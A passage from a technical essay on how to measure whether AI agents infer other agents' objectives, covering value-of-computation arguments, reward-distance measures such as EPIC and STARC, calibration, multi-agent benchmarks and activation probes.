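| A is right after inferring from one trip | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Value of the inference, before its cost | 0.29 | 0 |

In the original layout, if the earlier trip was to the apples, A's probability of "no preference" rises to 0.88. B will then go to the apples again with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. An earlier trip to the berries helps A equally, so A should infer whenever the penalty for inferring is less than 0.29.

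With the berries 7 steps away, B will probably take the apples whatever it prefers. The earlier trip still provides about 0.05 bits of information about B's preference, but even certainty that B prefers berries would not change A's choice, because A would still expect B at the apples 88% of the time. An agent that meta-reasons well should therefore infer B's preference only in the original layout, unless it expects to use what it learns elsewhere.

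### Thinking as a series of choices

A may have more than one trip to think about. Hay and colleagues treat thinking as its own decision problem, often called a meta-level decision problem. The state is the list of results from the computations so far. At each step, the agent either carries out another computation or stops and takes the action that looks best. Its score is the reward from that action minus a fixed amount for each computation.

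Suppose A has a long record of B's trips, and each trip A works through lowers its score by 0.02. After the first trip, A is right 79% of the time. The second trip alone can't improve on this. If it agrees with the first, A keeps its guess, and if it disagrees, the hypotheses are equally likely again, so A gains nothing by switching. But when they are equally likely, a third trip is worth 0.29, as the first was. A's best policy is to continue until trips to one food outnumber trips to the other by two. That takes 2.5 trips on average and makes A right 87% of the time, for a net score of 0.82, compared with 0.77 if it stops after one trip.

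An agent that considers only the next computation would stop after one trip. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy and point out that it tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also proved that the best policy computes whenever the myopic policy does, so the myopic policy can err only by computing too little.

They also proved that, under the best policy, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the original layout, A would be right 88% of the time instead of 50% if it knew B's preference for certain, so at a cost of 0.02 per trip it should work through at most 0.38 / 0.02 = 19 trips on average. With the berries 7 steps away, the limit is zero. A single decision can still take any number of trips, because whenever the record is level, A is back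 where it started and the next trip is worth as much as the first. A can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision was worth without making a mistake.

### Deciding how to decide

To find that the inference was worth 0.29, A had to work out what it would conclude from each of the two possible trips. That takes more work than drawing a conclusion from the one trip it saw. Checking whether that calculation was worthwhile would take yet another calculation.

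Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is to choose an amount. A fuller description adds the choice of how to deliberate about the amount, and a still fuller one adds the choice of how to pick a method of deliberation, with no obvious place to stop. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that making the best choice at one level takes a great deal of computation one level up, partly because the number of possible states and actions grows.

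One theoretical answer is to extend the regress of deciding how to decide beyond every finite level. Lipman (1991) does this in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* and obtains a model of everything the agent believes it could do, including every way of refining its own beliefs. In that model the agent must choose the option that seems best to it, so we can consistently assume that an agent with limited reasoning uses the best procedure. Thorstad doubts that real agents face such a problem, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the last and soon adds little. In daily life people stop at some finite point, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asks what makes it rational to do so.

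Thorstad also objects to judging an action only by the deliberation behind it. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Trusting quick answers may be sensible in general, because checking them all would take too much effort, but this one is still wrong. Similarly, if A sensibly skips the inference and then meets B at the bush, it made a bad choice about where to go even though it made a good one about how much to think. An experimenter should score the two choices separately.

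Practical methods stop the regress by using a rule that takes little computation to apply, such as the myopic policy. Callaway and colleagues instead learned a rule in advance, estimating the value of a computation from two quantities that are easier to calculate: the gain from a single computation and the gain from perfect information. The first is usually too low an estimate and the second too high, so their method learns how much weight to give each, and how much to allow for the resources that future computations will use.

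They tested it on an agent that predicts which of two outcomes will happen, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The agent can first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, losing some points for each. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, and the learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the optimum, however many points each piece of evidence took away. Where it was optimal to gather more than one piece, the learned rule beat the myopic policy by 20.3% on average. The agent still uses computation to reason about its reasoning, but mostly during training instead of before every decision.

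### Watching others or exploring alone

People face a similar choice when they can either watch someone else or find things out for themselves. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with a treasure hunt on a 12-by-11 grid. The participant has to reach a treasure chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier. To pass the barrier, the participant needs an amulet from one of several wizards, but doesn't know which one has it. Other agents, controlled by the computer, are after their own chests, and most of them know where the amulet is. On each turn the participant either moves or watches another agent take one step. Moving uses 3 points, approaching a wizard uses 5 and watching uses 1, and unused points count towards a bonus.

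Their Rational Mentalizing model compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

Q = Σ p(i) (T(i) + C(i))

Here i is a hypothesis about what the other agent wants and believes, and p(i) is its probability, inferred by inverse planning. T(i) is how many more steps of watching it would take to locate the amulet (or rule the hypothesis out), with 1 point lost per step, and C(i) is the number of points lost on the participant's own route afterwards. For example, if the participant would lose 50 points on average by trying the wizards in turn, but 35 on the route left after four steps of watching, then watching first is better because it loses 39 points in total.

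The researchers recruited 321 people for four experiments and kept the data of 298. They set the model's parameters in advance and never fitted them to people's behaviour. They also tested versions of the model with one or both of its parts removed. The table shows how closely each version's predictions of the number of steps watched correlated with what people did in the first two experiments:

| Version of the model | One agent, one chest | One agent, three chests |
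|---|---|---|
| Infers goals and weighs costs | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Weighs costs only | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Infers goals only | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The version that inferred goals without weighing whether this was worthwhile watched more than people did. For instance, people hardly watched at all in three maps of the first experiment, where they started close to the wizards and could explore with little effort, but this version kept watching. On a stricter measure that also penalises predictions of the wrong size, the full model scored 0.89 across all four experiments, and no other version scored above 0.21.

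People also chose which agent to watch based on what they could expect to learn. In the fourth experiment, one of the other agents was a novice who didn't know which wizard had the amulet. When there were few wizards and the novice was near one, people watched the novice, because its next moves would show whether that wizard had the amulet. When there were many wizards, they watched the expert.

The earlier study, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, used 54 versions of a similar game and recruited 222 people. The correlation between the model and people was 0.83. On one map, adding two wizards raised the average number of steps people watched from 2.86 to 7.0. Participants spent an average of 77.43 points per game, within 1% of the full model's 76.72, though the full model isn't necessarily optimal. The version with neither part spent 86.02.

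In both studies, people watched slightly more than the model did. The 2025 paper suggests they wanted to be sure the other agent's last move wasn't a mistake, and Ying and colleagues add curiosity as a possible reason.

These experiments are good evidence about whether people weigh what they could learn from another agent against what they must pay to watch it. They are weaker evidence about whether people ration their thinking, because participants paid to watch but faced no penalty for making inferences. The model faced no such penalty either, since the researchers computed its inferences beforehand. Its decision whether to watch even depends on reasoning about the other agent's goal. An experiment on rationing thought would need to penalize inference itself, perhaps by giving participants a second task that competes for their attention.

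### Starting with a simple model

An observer can also choose between a model of the target that needs little computation and one that needs more. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, compared such models on human data. ("Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option.) They collected 687 paths from 122 people moving through mazes with up to four exits. Some people could see the whole maze and the exit they needed, some the whole maze but not which exit was which, and some the exit but only the part of the maze around them.

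The simplest model assumes that the person knows everything. It infers only which of four exits they want. The full model also considers 24 possible beliefs about where the exits are and two possible beliefs about the maze, which gives 192 combinations. A switching model starts with the simplest model and adds up the surprise of each move, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When the total passes a threshold, it tests the simplest model and two others of intermediate complexity on the path so far and continues with the one that fits best. It also raises the threshold by half, which makes it less quick to compare models again.

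| Model | Average surprise over a path (lower is better) | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 47.8 | 1.2 ms |
| Full | 43.7 | 33.2 ms |
| Switching | 34.2 | 2.6 ms |

Whether the full model predicted better than the simplest one depended on what people knew. When people could see everything, the full model did much worse, scoring 29.1 against 13.8 (lower scores are better), because it spread its predictions over beliefs that nobody held. When people had to search for the right exit, it did much better, scoring 48.9 against 75.4.

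The switching model's speed is an advantage, but its accuracy may be partly hindsight. Pöppel and Kopp mention that its score is the same as that of the model it ends up with, which suggests that the score leaves out the early mistakes that made it switch. The human data also come from the people being observed, so the data don't show how human observers decide when to think harder.

Surprise is a trigger that takes little compute, but it can be a poor guide to the value of thinking about another agent. In the original forager layout, A expects each trip with probability 0.5, so neither is more surprising, yet the inference is worth 0.29. Pöppel and Kopp's second measure of surprise, which compares a move with the most likely alternative, would be zero. With the berries 7 steps away, a trip to the berries has a probability of only 0.06 and would surprise A greatly, but nothing A could infer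 from it would change A's choice. A rule based on this measure would make A think about B only in the layout where doing so is useless.

### A causal model of when to engage

Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, tries to state in general terms when an agent in a conflict should model its opponent's mind. The model starts from four facts: how complex the conflict is, how far the two sides hold different information, whether the conflict has an analytical solution such as a Nash equilibrium, and how sophisticated the agent is. From these it derives what the agent perceives, including how sophisticated its opponent seems. The agent engages theory of mind when

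λ₁ IA + λ₂ (1 − AT) + λ₃ |RS − 1| > θ

Here IA is the difference in information, from 0 to 1. AT is how far the agent can work out a solution without modelling the opponent, and RS is the agent's sophistication divided by the opponent's apparent sophistication. The weights λ and the threshold θ are unspecified. Once the agent starts modelling the opponent, it can still reject what it infers, for example because the opponent's signals are weak.

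The formula doesn't quite match Gurney's explanation, which treats a difference in information as a precondition because without one there is nothing to infer. Since the formula adds its terms, the other terms can pass the threshold on their own. With every weight at 1, a threshold of 0.8, no difference in information and an AT of 0.1, the total is at least 0.9, so the agent engages. Gurney acknowledges this and says that multiplying by IA would express the precondition more precisely, but keeps the sum for its flexibility.

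The rule also has no term for the computation needed to model the opponent, or for how much modelling would improve the agent's choice. A knows equally little about B's preference in both forager layouts, so the rule could distinguish the layouts only through AT, and only if knowing that B will almost certainly take the apples counts as having a solution. The paper doesn't say how to score this.

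Gurney's paper reports no test of the model. It does not specify the exact form of several equations, and it describes validation by simulation as the next step. Its main prediction is that an agent following the rule will understand its opponent about as accurately as other methods allow, with fewer cycles of reasoning.

The paper also describes ASIST, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that built AI helpers with abilities like theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. The teams could do the tasks without much social reasoning, so those abilities could add little. To avoid this problem, an experimenter should calculate the value of inference about other agents in each layout before testing anyone in it.

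### Measuring how an agent allocates its thought

An experimenter who has those values can check whether an agent's effort follows them. Suppose an inference must be worth more than 0.5 to justify the computation. In the original layout, A should skip the inference when the right bush yields 1, because the inference is then worth only 0.29, but should carry it out when the right bush yields 3, because it is then worth 0.87. With the berries 7 steps away, A should skip it however much the right bush yields. An agent that thinks harder whenever more is at stake would choose correctly in the original layout but would make unnecessary inferences when the berries are 7 steps away.

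Regret measures how much an agent loses by allocating its thought badly. It is the net score under the best allocation minus the agent's own net score. The table returns to a cost of 0.02 per trip and a reward of 1, with the two layouts equally common:

| A's rule | Net score, berries 3 steps away | Net score, berries 7 steps away | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infer | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
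| Always work through one trip | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Always continue until one food is two ahead | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Continue until two ahead, in the original layout only | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0 |

The third rule has very little regret even though it never decides whether to think about B, because the penalty for thinking is small here. With a penalty of 0.2 per trip, working through one trip in every layout has an average regret of 0.10, compared with about 0.05 for never inferring. An experimenter should therefore test several penalties and report effort in each layout as well as the average regret.

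Blocking the inference shows whether A's success depends on it. The experimenter could replace B's record with one from an unrelated forager, so that A has just as much to read but can learn nothing about B. If A had been using the record, its accuracy should fall from 0.79 to 0.50 in the original layout and stay at 0.94 in the other. If accuracy in the original layout doesn't fall, A must be predicting B from something else, such as a cue in B's starting position. If accuracy falls in both layouts, the replacement has probably disrupted more than the inference. The treasure-hunt studies removed inference from their models but not from their participants, so they don't show how much worse people would do without it.

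### Why the amount of computation isn't enough

Experimenters can easily record how much an agent computes. For a language model, they can count reasoning tokens, the words and pieces of words it produces before answering. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* applies the value of computation to this kind of reasoning. But a high count doesn't show that the model chose to reason longer because the benefit justified the extra computation. The prompt may have been longer or the problem harder, or training may have taught the model to write at length about anything that mentions another agent. The tokens may not even be about B's preference. Some agents can't vary how much they compute. Raileanu and colleagues' agent, for example, did the same amount of inference after every move.

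The inference takes the same steps in both forager layouts, except that one has a 7 where the other has a 3. If A reasons about B's preference at length in the original layout and hardly at all in the other, the difficulty of the inference can't explain the difference. Thinking also has to reduce A's reward, or A's instructions at least have to include a penalty for it, because otherwise A has no reason to stop.

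Even then, A may have learned in training to ignore B whenever the berries are far away. The experimenter can check this by leaving the berries 7 steps away and moving the apples to 5 steps away. The trips then differ in value by 2 under either hypothesis, as they did originally, so the inference is worth 0.29 again and A should start thinking about B again.

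## Measuring whether an agent has inferred an objective

An agent can spend the right amount of thought on another agent and still reach the wrong conclusion. The experimenter knows B's true objective and can therefore check A's conclusion in four ways: compare the inferred reward function with the true one, calculate the loss from acting on the inferred function, test A's predictions of B's actions, or measure A's performance on its own task. A can score well on any one of these measures without having inferred B's objective.

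### Distance between reward functions

The difference between two reward functions depends on their scale, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether A has inferred B's objective. If A infers rewards ten times as large as the true ones, the difference is large, although both lead to the same best behaviour. If all the rewards are tiny, the difference between a reward function and its exact opposite is small. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, but potential shaping still affects it. In the earlier shaping example, B's three steps to the berries earned −1, −1 and 7 under the original rewards and 1, 1 and 3 under the shaped ones, while the step to the apples earned 3 under both. The correlation over these four steps is 0.90 rather than 1, although B behaves identically.

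Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove the shaping before they calculate the correlation. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)]

Here X and Y are states and U is an action, all drawn at random, and E averages over the draws. Shaping by a potential Φ changes all four terms. If m is the average potential of a random state, the changes are:

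| Term | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, U, Y) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, U, Y) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(X, U, Y) | γm − γ²m |

These add up to zero, so the original and shaped rewards have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with two reward functions for a 3-by-3 grid with a cliff. Both have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends, but different ones if it can slip. The distance between them is 0.27, so EPIC detects a difference that the agent's behaviour would not reveal if it never slipped.

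The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which moves the experimenter includes. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near an out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 using moves from an expert, who never goes to that spot, and 0.397 using a mixture of expert and random moves. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as the larger figure suggests. The standard form of the measure also requires rewards for jumps between arbitrary pairs of states, and many of these jumps are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function can give inaccurate values for such jumps because they are so unlike its training data.

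### What STARC changes

EPIC treats two rewards as different if they differ only in how they are spread over chance outcomes, like the earlier penalties of 2 for each slip in the mud or 1 for every crossing. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove this difference too. One of their standard forms is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

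S′ is the next state, drawn from the environment's rules, and V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. Averaging over S′ removes the difference between the two mud penalties. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels what shaping adds to the reward. The result is how much better an action is than the fixed policy's average. Dividing by the overall size of these numbers removes the scale, and the distance between the two reward functions' results is then zero exactly when the functions rank all policies in the same order.

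Both measures bound regret, the reward lost by following a policy chosen for the wrong reward function. EPIC's upper bound is often too loose to be useful. It includes a factor that can reach 2,500 on a grid of 25 squares with four moves, if the experimenter gives equal weight to every combination of starting square, move and ending square. STARC gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so a small STARC distance is necessary as well as sufficient for small worst-case regret.

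Skalse and colleagues also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples is less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimates still ranked the alternatives sensibly. In a small environment, the experimenter can avoid this problem by calculating the distance exactly.

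### Distances when other agents are present

Skalse and colleagues leave environments with several agents to future work. One difficulty is that C is part of B's environment, so the STARC distance between two possible objectives for B depends on C's policy. Suppose C always reaches the berries first. B then never gets any, so "no preference" and "prefers berries" rank its options identically and the distance between them is zero. If C leaves, the two objectives rank the trips in opposite orders. If C responds to B, there is no fixed policy to put into the calculation. An experimenter can calculate the distance separately for several versions of C and report the largest. EPIC doesn't use the environment's rules, so it can give one figure for all versions of C, but only if the chosen moves include some in which B gets the berries.

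Ignoring scale can also be a mistake when there are several agents. Suppose A infers B's rewards correctly except that every number is ten times too large. Both distances are zero, but A would favour B far too often when choosing whether to feed B or C. If A will weigh one agent's reward against another's, the experimenter should also compare the rewards in a common unit, such as how many steps each agent would walk for a portion of berries.

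### Regret from acting on the inferred reward

An experimenter can measure regret instead of comparing reward functions. Regret is the true reward lost by following a policy that is best for the inferred reward function. It directly measures what matters to someone who wants to help B, but it can miss large errors in that function. Suppose A correctly infers that apples are worth 4 to B, but thinks berries are worth 12 when they are worth 8. In the original layout, A would correctly send B to the berries, so the regret is zero. If the berries were 7 steps away, A would still send B there, expecting 12 − 7 = 5. B would really get 8 − 7 = 1 instead of the 3 it could have had from the apples, so the regret would be 2.

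Regret can also be high because the policy failed to learn from a good reward function. In a small environment, the experimenter can rule this out by solving for the best policy exactly. The policy tested also has to be a new one, not the one learned alongside the reward function. In one of Gleave and colleagues' maze tasks, an inverse reinforcement learning method produced both a reward function and a policy. That policy scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 achieved by training on the true reward, but a new policy trained on the inferred reward scored only −27.3. Good behaviour from an agent trained by such a method is therefore poor evidence that its reward function is right.

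### Predictions and the simple rules that match them

Many observers never output a reward function, but an experimenter can still ask them what B will do next. However, they can often predict this without knowing B's objective.

Suppose A sees B take the berries once in the original layout. The experimenter then either mirrors the layout, so that each food is on the opposite side at the same distance, or leaves the foods where they are but moves the berries back to 7 steps away. The table shows how often A would predict B's next trip correctly by inferring B's preference, and how often three simpler rules would:

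| How A predicts | Mirrored layout | Berries 7 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Infers B's preference | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| B goes to the same side | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Generic forager, with either preference equally likely | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| B takes the same food | 0.79 | 0.11 |

In the mirrored layout, inference predicts berries and is right 79% of the time, as in the previous section. But A would do equally well by assuming that B always takes the same food. That rule fails when the berries are 7 steps away, because even a B that prefers berries usually takes the apples. The generic model does as well as inference in that layout, since it predicts apples without using any information about B. An experiment therefore needs both layouts to rule out all three rules.

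If B had taken the apples on the first trip, the same-food rule would be right 98% of the time with the berries 7 steps away. The experimenter therefore has to report the trials that began with berries separately, because pooling them with the uninformative trials that began with apples would obscure the difference.

A more complicated rule could still pass both tests, such as "B takes the same food unless it is more than 5 steps away". Moving the apples to 5 steps while keeping the berries at 7 would distinguish this rule from inference. An agent that infers B's objective would then predict berries and be right 79% of the time, while an agent using the rule would predict apples and be right 21% of the time. No set of layouts can rule out every possible rule, but with each new layout, the rules that still pass are closer to a calculation that weighs how much B values each food against the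 distance to it.

### Calibration

Counting correct predictions doesn't measure how confident A was. A is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. Suppose A assumes beta is 3 when it is really 1, and so underestimates how often B makes mistakes. After seeing B go to the berries once, A gives a probability of 0.995 that B will choose them again in the mirrored layout. A makes the same prediction as an observer with the right beta and is correct equally often, but it is badly overconfident.

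The log score measures this by averaging −log₂ of the probability A gave to what actually happened, so lower is better:

| Observer, in the mirrored layout | Correct predictions | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the preference with the right beta | 0.79 | 0.74 bits |
| Infers the preference with beta = 3 | 0.79 | 1.61 bits |
| Generic forager model | 0.50 | 1 bit |

The overconfident observer scores worse than one with no information specific to B. Calibration alone doesn't show that an observer has inferred B's objective either, because the generic model is perfectly calibrated here. It assigns each food a probability of 0.5, and over all of B's possible first trips, each food turns up half the time.

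If A chooses between listed objectives, the experimenter can apply the same score to the probability A gave the true one. Merely learning B's habits would improve A's prediction score but not this one, though A could still improve this one by learning in training which objective is most common.

### Knowing what another agent wants and acting on it

The fourth score is how well A does at its own task. In the previous section's game, where A has to avoid B's bush, a high score is no evidence of inference when the berries are 7 steps away, because A could average 0.94 there without inferring anything. The share of the possible improvement that A achieves is a better measure. In the original layout, inferring from one trip raises A's average by 0.29, and knowing B's preference would raise it by 0.38, so A achieves 76% of the possible improvement after one trip.

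An agent may also know what B wants and fail to act on that knowledge. Literal theory of mind is the ability to answer questions about what others believe or want, and functional theory of mind is the ability to act well on the answers. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) measures both on the same tasks. The benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated house, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information, and can send a limited number of messages. A team passes the functional test by getting objects into the right places. At the end, the agents answer questions that test literal theory of mind, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

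To make sure that a failure reflects poor coordination, Juneja and colleagues first ran each task with everyone's private information revealed, and dropped the tasks that agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible. They then tested seven language models on a standard set and a hard set, running each task three times. The table shows the average success rate per run for four of them:

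| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three runs, although they answered an average of 45.0% of the questions on those tasks. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use that information. Of the 40 failures they examined, 37 came from problems such as telling a partner something too late or asking it to enter a room it couldn't reach.

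The hard set supports that conclusion much better than the standard set, where both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions. The gap on the hard set is probably wider because the generator's examples were mostly tasks that models had failed to complete. The reported percentages and margins of error also match a small sample of 40 tasks per set. Newer models have replaced most of the seven, so the zeros don't show what current models can do. The questions are about what other agents know, so they don't directly test whether a model has inferred what those agents want.

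Negotiation could provide such a test. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examines whether a language model maintains any model of its partner or only continues the conversation plausibly. It draws on a well-known error in which human negotiators assume that the other side's preferences are opposed to their own, even on issues where both sides want the same thing. An agent that calculates correctly may still make this error and misjudge its partner's objective.

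### When accurate inferences do harm

Even an accurate observer can do worse than one that ignores other agents, if mistakes are expensive. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, an October 2026 paper, study a coordinator that acts on what it infers about its teammates. They set the benefit at 0 for a coordinator that does nothing with its inferences and 1 for one that knows the truth. If a correct inference contributes 1, a wrong one contributes ℓ, and the coordinator is right with probability a, the benefit is

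a + (1 − a)ℓ

At A's accuracy of 0.79, the benefit is 0.58 if a mistake loses as much as a correct inference gains (ℓ = −1). If a mistake loses four times as much (ℓ = −4), the benefit is −0.05, and A would do better to ignore its inferences. A breaks even at 50% accuracy in the first case and 80% in the second, although B's preference is equally hard to infer in both.

With several observers, it also matters whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two observers are each right 80% of the time:

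| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Team fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Team fails if either is wrong | 36% | 20% |

If two observers make the same mistakes, the second can't catch the first one's errors. But sharing mistakes helps when any single error is fatal, because there are fewer occasions on which at least one observer is wrong. Each observer's accuracy is 80% whether or not they share mistakes, so accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

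Beaumaster and Schrater tested these ideas in a task-assignment game, a foraging game and Hanabi, with trained classifiers, a Bayesian observer and five language models. In task assignment, the classifiers rarely made the harmful kind of mistake, but they failed an accuracy threshold in 33 of the 35 cases where they would have helped. In Hanabi, where shared mistakes do more damage, observers passed the threshold even though they made the team perform worse.

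Better models still made shared mistakes. The error rate on teammates that the models had evidence about was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three observers misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the observers' mistakes had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

Instead of using an accuracy threshold, the paper proposes estimating the benefit based on how much harm mistakes do, how they interact and how often they occur together. The experimenter measures the harm by replaying games with errors deliberately inserted. In a preregistered test on seven new classifiers, choosing by this method gave an average regret of 0.004, compared with 0.479 for choosing by accuracy. The theory was less successful elsewhere, and 21 of the paper's 73 preregistered predictions failed, including the prediction that shared mistakes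 would help in a version of Hanabi where a single error can end the game. The results are still a strong argument for measuring how an observer's inferences affect the team as well as how often those inferences are right.

### Unfamiliar partners

An observer that does well with the agents it trained with may have learned their habits rather than inferred their objectives. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, where three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, for a shared reward. During training, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one training run, the third agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so its partners didn't need to watch it. The researchers then paired each agent with two simple programs that each always went to a fixed landmark, leaving one free. The agents succeeded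 65 to 78% of the time when the free landmark was their favourite, but only 2 to 5% of the time when it was one they almost never chose. Shuffling the agents' positions in each other's observations during training largely fixed the problem.

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (*TOM2VEC*, October 2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to anticipate its partner, then tested it with unfamiliar partners. During training, the model plays with a copy of itself. Before acting, it produces ten latent tokens, each a list of numbers, and training makes these resemble the copy's internal states as the copy reasons about its own move. The model never trains on the game's score. In later games, it has no access to its partner's reasoning and bases its actions partly on the tokens it predicts.

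| Agent | Average Overcooked score |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 94.7 |
| Prompted to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe its partner's thoughts in words | 97.6 |
| Trained to predict latent tokens | 106.7 |
| Told its partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 |

The latent tokens produced about half the improvement that came from knowing the partner's intentions. The method also raised the share of successful deals in a negotiation game from 62% to 71%, compared with 68% for prompting. In Overcooked, the trained model scored 17.3 points higher than the untrained model when paired with GPT-5.4, which it had never trained with, and did at least as well when paired with a model from the Gemma-4 family.

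This is good evidence that the model learned something useful about partners in general. In Overcooked, though, the partner has no private objective to infer. Negotiation is closer to value learning, because each party has its own preferences. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested whether the tokens reflect the partner by deriving some from a false description of the partner's situation. These tokens fitted the partner's real thoughts less well. That test measures what the tokens contain. A further test could measure whether the model relies on them, by swapping in tokens from a different partner and recording whether the model acts differently.

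### Reading an objective from an agent's activations

If agent A is a neural network, an experimenter can check whether it has information about agent B's preference by training a probe, a simple model that predicts some fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). If the probe can predict B's preference, A has that information in some form, even if A never reports it.

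Matiisen and colleagues trained probes on the activations of each agent's network to predict where its partners would end up. With shuffled training, the probes were right 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Probes trained on the agent's raw observations did less well, so the network had made the information easier to read. Without shuffling, a probe could score well by always predicting a partner's favourite landmark, regardless of what the agent's network represented. The probes also beat chance at the first step, when the partners' movements had revealed almost nothing. The agents may therefore have worked out who was closest to which landmark, which is a useful prediction but requires no inference from behaviour.

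*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) gives clearer evidence that agents learn about partners from experience with them. The researchers trained agents in Overcooked with partners who were fast or slow at two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The agent could tell its partner which job to do. At the start of an episode, probes of the agent's memory predicted the partner's speeds no better than chance, but they improved as the two worked together. When a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through, soup production recovered, and the agent's memory came to resemble its memory of partners like the new one.

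The researchers also removed parts of the training. Probes did worse on agents that couldn't assign jobs and on agents trained with only one partner. But they could still recover some information about the partner's speed from both, even though an agent with only one training partner had no reason to tell partners apart. So an agent can record information about a partner without having learned to use it. The study trained and tested each probe on the same partners, in different episodes. Testing on unseen partners would be stricter. The agents also represented a partner's ability rather than an objective.

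### Why a probe needs an intervention

An experimenter can test whether an agent uses the information by changing it and seeing what the agent does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) edits the activations of a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle so that a probe gives a different answer, then counts how often the agent's action changes to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar method to make an agent follow a different plan. Edits to the agent's own route in the third layer of its network worked 98.8% of the time with trained probes and 27.8% with random ones. For edits to a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Because random edits can produce the expected behaviour fairly often, a success rate means little without them for comparison. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual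 Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds two more comparisons, one with no edit and one with an edit towards the wrong target.

These experiments involve single agents. When there are several agents, changing one action affects what all of them do afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore removes a piece of information from a language model's activations and lets the agents keep playing, so that the effect can be measured over the whole game rather than only on the next action.

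The forager layouts can also help check whether an edit to A's activations changes what A infers about B. Suppose A has inferred that B prefers berries, and the experimenter edits A's activations to represent "no preference". In the original layout, A should now expect B at the apples and go to the berries instead. With the berries 7 steps away, A should go to the berries with or without the edit, because B will probably take the apples under either objective. If an edit changes A's choice in both layouts, it has probably altered the choice directly rather than by changing what A infers about B.

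### How many independent results an experiment has

An experimenter testing whether a training method produces agents that infer objectives has to count trained populations (groups of agents trained separately from different random starting points) rather than episodes. Agents that train together adapt to one another, and another training run may produce different habits. Even a million episodes from one population may therefore amount to a single result.

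Suppose that average accuracy varies between populations with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that each prediction is right about 79% of the time. The standard error, the typical error in the overall average, is then

√(0.10² / populations + 0.79 × 0.21 / total episodes)

| Populations | Episodes for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
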